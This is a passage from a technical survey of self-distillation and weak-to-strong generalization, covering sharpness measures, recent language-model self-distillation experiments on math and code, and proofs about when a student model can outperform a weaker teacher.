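Teacher and student are trained with the same recipe, so their layers are unlikely to differ in scale by a factor of 10, but much smaller differences still matter. ResNets contain normalization layers that cancel the scale of the weights before them. If those weights are 10% larger in the student, the curvature with respect to them is 17% lower for the same function. Pham and colleagues cite the objection but measure the ordinary trace and $\lambda_{\max}$, so part of the difference they found could come from a difference in scale.

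Adaptive sharpness addresses this problem by making the disturbance to each weight proportional to the weight's size. In the two-weight example, the adaptive version of the trace is $2w_1^2w_2^2$, which equals 2 for both models.

### Weak correlation with accuracy

A measure that ignores scale may still fail to predict accuracy. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on several large groups of networks:

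- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative.
- Among 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04.
- Among 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, flatter networks were clearly more accurate, but only within groups that used the same augmentation. Across all of them, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for the scale of the logits.

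The ResNet result is the most relevant to self-distillation. Teacher and student normally share their architecture and augmentation, so they might belong to a group in which flatness is informative. But the teacher and student differ in their training targets, and Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't group the ResNets by target. They also found that sharpness largely reflects the learning rate, which helps generalization in some settings and harms it in others.

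More recent work has not settled whether flatter solutions generalize better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems in which flat solutions fail on new data while sharp ones generalize perfectly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, find that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn, and can increase with a tighter decision boundary even when the network generalizes perfectly.

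By contrast, *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) proposes a soft rank of the Hessian, roughly a count of the directions with substantial curvature. The paper shows that, under some further conditions, the soft rank captures the expected gap between training and test loss for well-calibrated networks. It also shows that a related measure works if the network isn't too overconfident. Nobody seems to have applied the soft rank to self-distilled students. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) describes an optimizer that lowers both sharpness and test loss on synthetic data. However, validation loss also fell during the ordinary training before the optimizer was applied, even though sharpness did not.

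### The effect of soft targets on curvature

Soft labels might change the measured curvature whether or not they help the student. Two effects pull in opposite directions.

Softer labels lower curvature. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) proves that a network that fits its targets must be at least as steep as the distance between two targets divided by the distance between their inputs. In a two-class problem, hard labels for different classes are 1.41 apart. Labels that give 90% to one class and 10% to the other are only 1.13 apart, so the network can be 20% less steep. MacDonald and colleagues confirmed that label smoothing reduced how much the loss sharpened early in training.

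The second effect raises curvature. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Hard labels push $p$ towards 1, and at 99.9% the curvature is 0.001. A soft target of 90% keeps the curvature at 0.09. Over a full training run, MacDonald and colleagues saw sharpness fall to zero with hard labels and level off above zero with smoothed ones. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves the same difference in the limit of long training. Weight decay stops sharpness from falling to zero by keeping the logits finite. In the experiments that used weight decay, SAM was the only technique tested that reliably reduced sharpness at the end of training, and label smoothing did not.

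So soft targets don't automatically produce a flat minimum. The measured flatness also depends on the loss. Suppose a network's two logits differ by 4. On hard labels at a temperature of 1, the curvature with respect to that difference is 0.018. For the distillation loss at a temperature of 4, with the usual factor of $T^2$, it is 0.197, or 11 times as high, for the same weights. Pham and colleagues don't specify which loss they used for the students. A label-smoothed network of equal average softness would have been a useful control for showing how much of the flatness depends on having a teacher.

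### Cause or by-product

In ridge regression, a student can have a much lower error than its teacher without reaching a flatter minimum. The Hessian of $\|y-X\beta\|^2$ is $2X^\top X$, which doesn't depend on the labels or the fitted coefficients. Teacher and student therefore have the same $\lambda_{\max}$ and trace, and these remain equal when the same penalty is added to both. This weakens the link that Pham and colleagues draw between their measurements and the regularization theorems.

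In deep networks, flatness could be a side effect of learning a smoother function. MacDonald and colleagues measured the norm of the input-output Jacobian, which describes how much a network's outputs change when its input changes slightly. Across learning rates, batch sizes and several kinds of regularization, this norm generally tracked the gap between training and test loss better than sharpness did. When flat networks generalized well, they usually had a small Jacobian norm too. If self-distillation makes a network less sensitive to its inputs, it could lower both curvature and test error without the lower curvature causing the lower error.

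The evidence doesn't establish that flatness causes the student's gain. On CIFAR-10, flatness looks like a by-product of self-distillation, and the SVHN results suggest that self-distillation doesn't consistently produce it. A stronger test would train teacher and student with SAM and tune $\rho$ separately for each. If flatness is the cause, self-distillation should add little accuracy once both models are equally flat by a scale-invariant measure.

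## Results from language models trained on their own outputs

In most of the experiments so far, the student started from new random weights. In 2026 language-model research on "self-distillation", the student usually starts as an exact copy of its teacher, a fully trained model, and continues training on text the model itself wrote. The term covers two procedures. In one, the teacher is the same model with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. In the other, the model trains on its own samples, without grading or added information.

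### A teacher with extra context

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO. The model answers a question $x$ with a text $y$, written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The developer then collects feedback $f$, such as an error message or another attempt that succeeded. With $f$ added to its prompt, the same model rereads its answer and predicts each token again. Training minimizes

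$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Only the left distribution, the student's, changes in response to the loss. If the student gave a faulty token 90% and the teacher, having read the error message, gives it 20%, the log-ratio is $\ln(0.2/0.9) = -1.5$, and training makes that token less likely. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same idea with a reference solution as the extra context.

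The teacher here has information that the student lacks, so the original puzzle doesn't arise. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much this information helps on 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model often got wrong. The model averaged 30% accuracy by itself and 98% with the full solution in its prompt. A student should be able to learn from such a teacher, but it is less clear that what it learns will help with new problems.

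### Where the gains come from

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues report 48.8% accuracy for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. But they trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases used to check each program. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the unseen problems.

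| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training problems by 18.4 points, even when measured with test cases it hadn't trained on, so the model had learned to solve those particular problems. Training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects and on tool use by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

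Adhinarta and colleagues also tested the method of *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Qwen3 models can answer directly or first write out long reasoning, which is called thinking mode. In the original experiments, the teacher had both the reference solution and thinking mode, and the student had neither. Varying the two separately gave these average accuracies for Qwen3-8B students on three sets of competition problems, with thinking mode off during the test:

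| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher with thinking mode | Teacher without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Before any training, the model scored 19.3% with thinking mode off and 63.1% with it on. The whole gain therefore depended on thinking mode, and the correct solution did not help. The students had started to write long reasoning, which the model could already do, in the mode meant for direct answers.

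Other kinds of context may work better. In Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's answer and rewrote the wrong ones. On 30 held-out problems, students trained with this feedback scored 5 points higher than those trained with reference solutions and 16 points higher than those trained with GRPO. A reference solution tended to lower the probability of tokens throughout the student's answer, even when the answer was correct, because the two were worded or organized differently. But the critic had 32 billion parameters and the student 1.7 billion, so the student was also learning from a much stronger model.

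### Losses in mathematical reasoning

A model also writes shorter answers, with fewer expressions of uncertainty, when its prompt contains a solution. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the answers written without help averaged 13,054 tokens and about 183 words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". The answers written with the full solution averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such words.

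Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 answers of one kind or the other. All the answers were correct.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on solution-guided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME25 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC23 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues argue that these losses come from the style of the guided answers, which sound certain because the model was given the solution. A student that copies this style stops expressing doubt and checking its steps, though it has no solution to rely on. Wrong targets can't explain the losses. Training on the unaided answers did little harm but brought no overall gain.

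SDPO caused similar losses. With full solutions as context, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME24 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC23. Using only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning, reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. Qwen3-8B also ended up below its starting accuracy on AIME24, though with thinking mode off it fell only from 25% to 23%.

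To test whether the missing uncertainty was a cause, Kim and colleagues penalized ten uncertainty words during GRPO training. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. The penalty also shortened the answers, so the drop may reflect less room to work as well as less expressed doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead told two models to reason without expressing doubt and fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct answers. Their AIME24 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, drops of only two and four problems out of 30.

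Training set size helps explain why SDPO looked so good in its first tests. When trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO learned them quickly and made its answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even on the training set. On new problems, SDPO did worst when trained on the fewest problems, and it still did worse than the starting model when trained on the full set of about 14,000. Confident, short answers seem to be enough when the same few kinds of problem recur.

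### Simple self-distillation on code

A model that trains on its own samples, without grading or extra context, should learn nothing on average. If $p(v)$ is its probability for token $v$, the expected training signal is

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla \log p(v) = \nabla \sum_v p(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Random sampling still moves the weights a little, but in no particular direction. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, a paper from Apple, by changing how the model samples. They raise the temperature and then drop the unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they set the temperature to 1.6. At each position, they kept at most the 20 most likely tokens, and of those only the smallest group that held at least 80% of the probability.

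The effect depends on how concentrated the distribution is. Suppose only one token makes sense at some point in a program, and the model gives it 95% and three others 2%, 2% and 1%. After these two steps, the first token has 100%. At a point where several continuations are reasonable, probabilities of 45%, 30%, 15%, 5% and 5% become 44%, 34%, 22%, 0% and 0%. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind of position a lock and the second a fork.

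They sampled one program for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. All six models improved. The table shows single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on LiveCodeBench v6 and the gain on the older, larger v5.

| Model | v6, before | v6, after | Gain on v6 (points) | Gain on v5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 12.9 | 8.5 |
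| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Some smaller models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, lost 6 points on AIME24 and 16 on writing shell scripts.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by the different temperatures that locks and forks need. A low temperature avoids mistakes at locks but makes the model repeat the same approach at forks, while a high temperature varies the approach but causes more mistakes at locks. Training makes mistakes at locks less likely, so the developer can then sample at a higher temperature and explore more at forks. In a toy model with one fork followed by three locks, the best possible success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%,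 and the best temperature from 0.64 to 2.09. Tuning the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct gave at most 43.5%, compared with 55.3% after training.

The model improved even when its training samples were incorrect or contained no usable code. In one test, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 without dropping unlikely tokens, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. A model trained on these outputs still rose from 42.4% to 48.1%. Their theory doesn't fully account for this result. According to their formula, a student that fits such samples exactly behaves like the original model at a higher temperature, so tuning the original model's temperature should have produced the same gain. Perhaps the student fitted the samples only partly, or the original model does well at temperatures above those they tested.

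Methods that grade the samples before training on them seem to work differently. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trains on programs that pass an automatic check and finds that a lenient check eliminates the gain. In these methods the check supplies new information, so its accuracy matters.

### Repeated rounds on code

*SPECTRUM* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran five rounds of self-distillation with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training each student on all of its predecessor's programs. With ordinary sampling, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but the programs became less varied. In 64 attempts at a problem, the average number of structurally different correct programs fell from 12.8 to 8.5, and the share of problems with at least one correct attempt fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. The model got better at problems it could already solve but stopped solving a few that it had solved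 only occasionally.

Apple's sampling recipe kept more of the variety, but pass@1 fell by 1.9 points over the five rounds. The original result came from a single round on larger models, so this is not clearly a failure to replicate it. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the temperatures of successive rounds multiply, so five rounds at 1.5, each fitted exactly, would act like a temperature of 7.6 on the tokens that remain. Long and colleagues tested every student at the same temperature, 0.8, and trained only one chain of students per method.

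### Noisy signals from a larger teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a separate teacher scores each token with the same log-ratio as in SDPO, $\ln(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{student}})$. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked the scores that larger Qwen3 teachers gave to the final answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They called a score noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for a wrong one. The share of noisy scores was 30.6% for the smallest teacher (4 billion parameters) and 50.6% for the largest (235 billion). The largest teacher gave negative scores to nearly all the answers, including 97.8% of the correct ones.

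Students trained on all the responses, only those with noisy scores, or only those without noisy scores improved at a similar rate and reached similar accuracy on AIME24. This is limited evidence against imitation because the noise was measured only on the final answer. A response can run to thousands of tokens, and the teacher's scores for the reasoning may have been useful even when its score for the final answer was wrong.

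A second experiment avoids this objection by removing the teacher. Ding and Zhang gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probabilities, and ignored the rest. The student did about as well as with a real teacher. When they made the penalty larger at positions where the student was more uncertain, the student reached 50.0%, against 35.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. A fixed positive score made the student produce garbled text.

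Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and samples the third. A score of −0.5 lowers that token's logit in proportion to 0.475 and raises the other two in proportion to 0.35 and 0.125. Many such updates remove unlikely tokens, much as Apple's truncation does. At least for this student, most of the gain didn't require imitating a teacher. It may have come partly from abilities the model already had, as in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments. The student started with thinking mode off, and its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during training.

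### Comparison with the classical accounts

Apple's method is the closest of these to self-distillation in the original sense, since the student gets no new information about which programs are correct. It also has a clear parallel in the regularization account. A ridge student without a penalty is identical to its teacher, and a language model trained on unaltered samples of its own text stays the same on average. In both cases, the gain depends on filtering out weak parts of the teacher's output. The ridge penalty does this during each fit, while Zhang and colleagues choose a filter and apply it before training. The ridge theorems don't determine which temperature or cutoff will help, so the experiment illustrates the principle but doesn't test the theorems.

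The denoising account explains these results less well. Unlikely tokens are a kind of noise, but the proofs about wrong labels rely on averaging the labels of similar examples, and here there are no original labels to correct. The model also improved after training on near-gibberish, so the programs it trains on needn't be cleaner than what it normally writes.

The self-distilled students here continue training from their teachers' weights, so they don't get a second random initialization that could lead them to learn different features. Apple's gains show that self-distillation can work without one, but the multi-view theory could still be right about image networks.

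SDPO and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* differ greatly from classical self-distillation because their teachers have extra context. On-policy distillation from a larger model isn't self-distillation, but Ding and Zhang's fixed scores, like training on uniform soft labels, raise the question of how much of the gain requires a teacher. A direct test would train a language model from scratch, then train a second one from a new random start on the first one's predictions for the same text. Furlanello and colleagues did this in 2018 with small models, which improved only when the loss also included the original text.

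## Proofs about teachers much smaller than their students

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4-level models on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and the students often did better than their teacher. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization and used it to model people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

Unlike the proofs about self-distillation, the proofs about weak teachers assume that the student has more capacity than the teacher, or better features. The student usually trains on new inputs instead of the teacher's training set. These inputs have only the teacher's labels, so the mixing weight $\xi$ has to be 1, and the strongest guarantee from the ridge regression proofs doesn't apply. Dang and colleagues showed that a student with the best $\xi$ improves on its teacher at almost every penalty, but a student with $\xi = 1$ can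 easily be worse than its teacher.

### A teacher with too little regularization

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes three ways a student can overcome these limits. In the simplest, teacher and student are ridge regressions on the same $d$ variables, so the student's only possible advantage is its penalty. The inputs vary equally in every direction, and the true coefficient vector $\beta_*$ has length 1 and a random direction. The teacher trains on $n_t$ examples with noisy labels, and the student trains on $n_s$ new inputs labeled by the teacher. Below, $q_t = d/n_t$, $q_s = d/n_s$, $\gamma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_s$ are the teacher's and student's penalties, with the loss averaged over examples.

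The student's fit shrinks the teacher's coefficients $\beta_t$. A little shrinkage in every direction lowers the error only if those coefficients are too large, that is, if

$$\beta_t^\top(\beta_t-\beta_*) > 0$$

When $d$, $n_t$ and $n_s$ are all large, this holds exactly when $\lambda_t < \gamma^2 q_t$, and $\gamma^2q_t$ is also the best penalty for the teacher. Three cases follow:

- If $\lambda_t \ge \gamma^2q_t$, the student can't beat the teacher at any penalty.
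- If $\lambda_t < \gamma^2q_t$ and there are more new inputs than variables, the student wins with any sufficiently small positive penalty.
- If $\lambda_t < \gamma^2q_t$ but there are fewer new inputs than variables, the student loses some of the teacher's signal as well. It can win only at a moderate penalty, and only if the teacher is far enough below its best penalty.

From Moniri and Hassani's error formula, the requirement in the last case works out to

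$$\frac{\gamma^2q_t-\lambda_t}{\sqrt{(1+q_t+\lambda_t)^2-4q_t}} > \frac{1}{4q_s-4\sqrt{q_s^2-q_s}-1}$$

One of their simulations has 500 variables, 2,000 labeled examples, 416 new inputs and a noise variance of 4. The teacher's best penalty is then 1, but the student can be more accurate than the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33.

This mechanism probably matters little for a teacher that is too small for its task, because such a teacher tends to miss real patterns and more shrinkage can't restore them.

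### A penalty that suits the task

A student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if its penalty favors the right direction. In Moniri and Hassani's second model, pretraining has given the student a direction $\hat\beta$, along which it pays almost no penalty. Let $\zeta$ be the cosine of the angle between $\hat\beta$ and the true coefficients. The difference between the student's error and the teacher's is then

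$$\Delta - \zeta^2\Delta_\Gamma$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference with an ordinary ridge penalty and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative.

With 500 variables, 2,000 examples for each model, a noise variance of 1 and the best penalty for the teacher, the student can't be more accurate than the teacher when $\zeta = 0$. By the formula, the best student has about 5% less error than the teacher at $\zeta = 0.68$ and about 62% less at $\zeta = 0.98$, excluding the noise in new labels. At 0.98, the student already has nearly the whole answer from pretraining, and it uses the teacher's labels mainly to learn how large the coefficient along $\hat\beta$ should be.

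### A pretrained student with the hard feature

Moniri and Hassani's third model allows the networks to learn features. The true label is a sum of two functions, each depending on a different direction of the input:

$$y = \sigma_e(\beta_e^\top x) + \sigma_h(\beta_h^\top x)$$

The easy function $\sigma_e$ has a linear part, so the labels correlate with the input along $\beta_e$, but the hard function $\sigma_h$ has no linear part. If $\sigma_h(z) = z^2-1$, the labels rise equally on both sides of zero, so there is no linear trend along $\beta_h$ for a single gradient step from random weights to pick up. Moniri and Hassani compare the two functions to two skills needed for a conversation in a new language: vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere.

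The teacher starts from random weights. After one gradient step, its first layer responds to the easy direction but not the hard one. The student's pretrained first layer already responds to the hard direction, and after one step on the teacher's labels it responds to both.

The theorem covers only the first layer and doesn't prove that the student's test error is lower. The teacher's labels contain no information about the hard feature, so the student would also have to learn from pretraining how that feature affects the answer. Moniri and Hassani add that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

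*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes gradient descent beyond a single step. Its teacher is a linear convolutional network, its student is a two-layer network with ReLU activations, and the data contain signals of varying difficulty. The student has an advantage here because it can represent nonlinear patterns.

### Random features and early stopping

In a random-feature network, the first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the output weights. A wider network has more neurons and is stronger. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a wide student can outperform a narrow teacher that supplied all its labels, if the student's training stops early.

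The teacher has unlimited correct labels, so all its errors come from having too few neurons. The student's output weights start at zero. As in the earlier regression models, the student learns fastest along directions with large eigenvalues, and with unlimited training time an extremely wide student becomes a copy of the teacher.

The student's possible gain can be calculated from the teacher's error. Let $L$ be that error, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1. The best teacher its features allow reproduces a fraction $1-L$ of the true function and adds spurious patterns. The missing part contributes $L^2$ to the error and the spurious patterns contribute $L(1-L)$. For $L = 0.1$, these are 0.01 and 0.09. If the spurious patterns lie in directions that the student learns slowly, early stopping can remove nearly all of the 0.09, but the 0.01 remains because early stopping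 can't restore the missing tenth of the true function.

Medvedev and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

$$L_{\text{student}} \ge \tfrac34\,L_{\text{teacher}}^2$$

The limit holds because a student whose weights start at zero can shrink parts of the teacher's predictions but can't enlarge them. If the teacher's error is 0.5, the student's is at least 0.19. A student that starts from pretrained weights can have an error below this limit, since those weights may already contain part of the answer.

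Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show when the student's error actually falls to the order of $L^2$. Inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the true function is a smooth pattern of degree $k$ (a spherical harmonic, which is a kind of polynomial), and the teacher has $d^\alpha$ ReLU neurons. For $\alpha > k$, the errors at a suitable stopping time are of the order

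$$L_{\text{teacher}} \sim d^{-(\alpha-k)}, \qquad L_{\text{student}} \sim d^{-2(\alpha-k)}$$

With $d = 100$, $k = 1$ and 10,000 teacher neurons, the error is roughly 1/100 for the teacher and 1/10,000 for the student, up to constant factors. For $\alpha \le k$, the teacher has too few neurons to learn the pattern, and neither error shrinks as $d$ grows. The result assumes that the random ReLU features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support. If the true function mixes patterns of several degrees, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller.

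Ridge penalties can have a similar effect. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* finds that the student can have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning that its error falls faster as the models and datasets grow.

The limit of $\tfrac34L^2$ applies to squared error and need not apply to classification. If a student learns the true function scaled down to 1% of its size, its squared error is large, but its predictions still have the right sign. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* proves that a student can classify successfully in a stylized model where the teacher's labels are close to random guesses. In other settings of the same model, the student also guesses.

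### Teacher errors that the student's features can't express

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies why a strong student improves when the teacher is also capable of the task. In its main theorem, neither model is trained with a penalty or early stopping. The teacher fits $n$ noisy labels using $d_w$ feature dimensions, and the student fits the teacher's predictions on $N$ new inputs using $d_s$ dimensions. The number $d_\cap$ measures how much the two sets of features overlap. It is 0 if they have nothing in common and at most the smaller of $d_s$ and $d_w$.

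With Gaussian features and enough data to determine both fits, the variances are

$$\text{Var}_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{\gamma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{student}} = \frac{\gamma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(d_\cap+\frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d_\cap)\right)$$

The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the shared features and reduces the rest by a factor of $d_s/N$. In their example, a car's brand is recognizable from its logo or its overall design. If the teacher uses the design, its errors depend on the design. For a student that uses the logo, those errors act like random noise and average out over many cars.

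Their simulations use $d_w = 200$ and $d_s = 100$. With 1,000 new inputs, the student's variance under the formula is 14.5% of the teacher's if the overlap is 10 and 50.5% if it is 90. More inputs can lower these figures only to 5% and 45%. If both models have identical features, the student gains nothing.

The theorem assumes that either set of features can represent the true function almost perfectly, so nearly all the error comes from label noise. When Dong, Li and colleagues lowered the noise until it no longer dominated the error, the student sometimes failed to beat the teacher. They also compared the student with a strong model trained directly on the teacher's $n$ labels. That model did better than the student with an overlap of 90, and with an overlap of 10 it overtook the student as $n$ grew.

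### A gain measured by disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a guarantee that requires no assumption about how the teacher learned. Suppose the set of functions available to the student contains the truth and is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in it. This is the case if training changes only a final linear layer and the right answer is a linear function of the student's features. If the student finds the available function closest to the teacher's predictions, then

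$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions. A teacher with an error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05 guarantees a student error of at most 0.15.

In the proof, the student is the point nearest the teacher in a convex set that contains the truth. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the Pythagorean theorem gives the inequality.

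Disagreement with the teacher is useful here only because the student can learn the true function. A student that is too simple for the task also disagrees with its teacher, without necessarily being more accurate. A student that can represent everything the teacher does has a misfit of zero and copies the teacher, so capacity alone doesn't help. The student has to be able to represent the true function and unable to represent some of the teacher's errors.

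Charikar and colleagues also cover a student that trains on $n$ examples and can only approximate the truth, with error $\varepsilon$. This adds terms of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $n^{-1/4}$ to the bound. At 10,000 examples, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 before any constants, which is larger than the whole gain in the example above.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to classification with cross-entropy in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The student must minimize the KL divergence with its own prediction as the first argument, whereas ordinary distillation puts the teacher's first. A single logistic layer doesn't give a convex set, so they average $k$ of them, and the remaining error term goes to zero as $k$ grows. Their guarantee is for cross-entropy, which can fall without any change in accuracy.

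### Too few inputs to copy the teacher

In the proofs so far, the student has a better penalty or better features, or it stops training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes all these advantages. Teacher and student are linear regressions on the same $p$ variables, with no penalty. Both are trained to convergence, which gives the smallest coefficients that fit their labels exactly.

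The student trains on the teacher's predictions for $m$ new inputs. If $m \ge p$, these determine the teacher completely and the student copies it. If $m < p$, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in the space spanned by the new inputs:

$$\hat\beta_S = P\hat\beta_T$$

where $P$ projects onto that space. Directions along which the inputs vary more tend to survive the projection better. The shortage of inputs thus acts as a penalty, which is why this result doesn't conflict with Xie and colleagues' proof that distillation without a penalty leads to the same solution as training on labels.

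Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance along the $i$-th direction is $i^{-\alpha}$, that the true coefficients are about equally large in every direction, and that the teacher had fewer noisy labels than variables. As $p$ grows, they find:

- For $1 < \alpha \le 2$, the student beats the teacher whenever $m$ is a fixed fraction of $p$ below 1.
- For $2 < \alpha \le 1+\sqrt2$, the fraction also has to exceed a critical value.
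- If $m$ stays fixed while $p$ grows, a student with too few inputs can be worse than its teacher, particularly when there is little label noise.

They ran a simulation with 400 variables, 200 labels and a noise variance of 0.5. The student needed about 17 new inputs to beat its teacher at $\alpha = 1.8$ and about 38 at $\alpha = 2.2$. The gain shrank to zero as $m$ approached 400.

The inputs must vary more in some directions than in others. If they vary equally in every direction, the projection keeps the same share of the true signal as of the teacher's error, so the student improves only on a teacher that is less accurate than predicting zero everywhere.

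Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyze linear random features, where the student can be wider than the teacher. In one of their settings, 20 of 400 variables carry the signal, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320. Their formulas predict that the student will be more accurate than its teacher with about 45 to 143 new inputs, and again with more than about 650. The shortage of inputs filters the teacher's errors in the lower range, and the student's limited width filters them in the upper range. Between the two ranges the student is less accurate than its teacher, so collecting more teacher labels can turn a gain into a loss. In this model, unlike the one without random features, a gain is possible only if the student has more features than the teacher.

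### Random and systematic errors

All these results depend on where the teacher's errors lie relative to the student's features. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 dog photos were taken in snow, and a teacher labels 200 of the 1,000 "cat". The student can't memorize individual photos. It sorts them into the groups it can tell apart and gives every photo in a group the teacher's most common label for that group. The table compares a student that can recognize snow with one that can't.

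| Snow photos labeled "cat" | Other photos labeled "cat" | Teacher accuracy | Student that recognizes snow | Student that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 15% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The teacher is equally accurate in every row. In the top row, its errors are random, and both students correct them all. In the bottom row, the teacher mislabels exactly the dogs in snow, and the student that recognizes snow learns to call them all cats. In the 70% row, this student corrects 60 random errors elsewhere but makes 60 new ones on dogs in snow, because averaging also removes the teacher's few correct labels there.

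In linear regression, random errors with variance $v$ in $N$ labels give a least-squares student with $d_s$ features an error of about $v\,d_s/N$. With 100 features and 10,000 inputs, that is 1% of the variance. But if the label error is a function of the student's features, the student learns it in full, as if it were part of the task, however large $N$ is.

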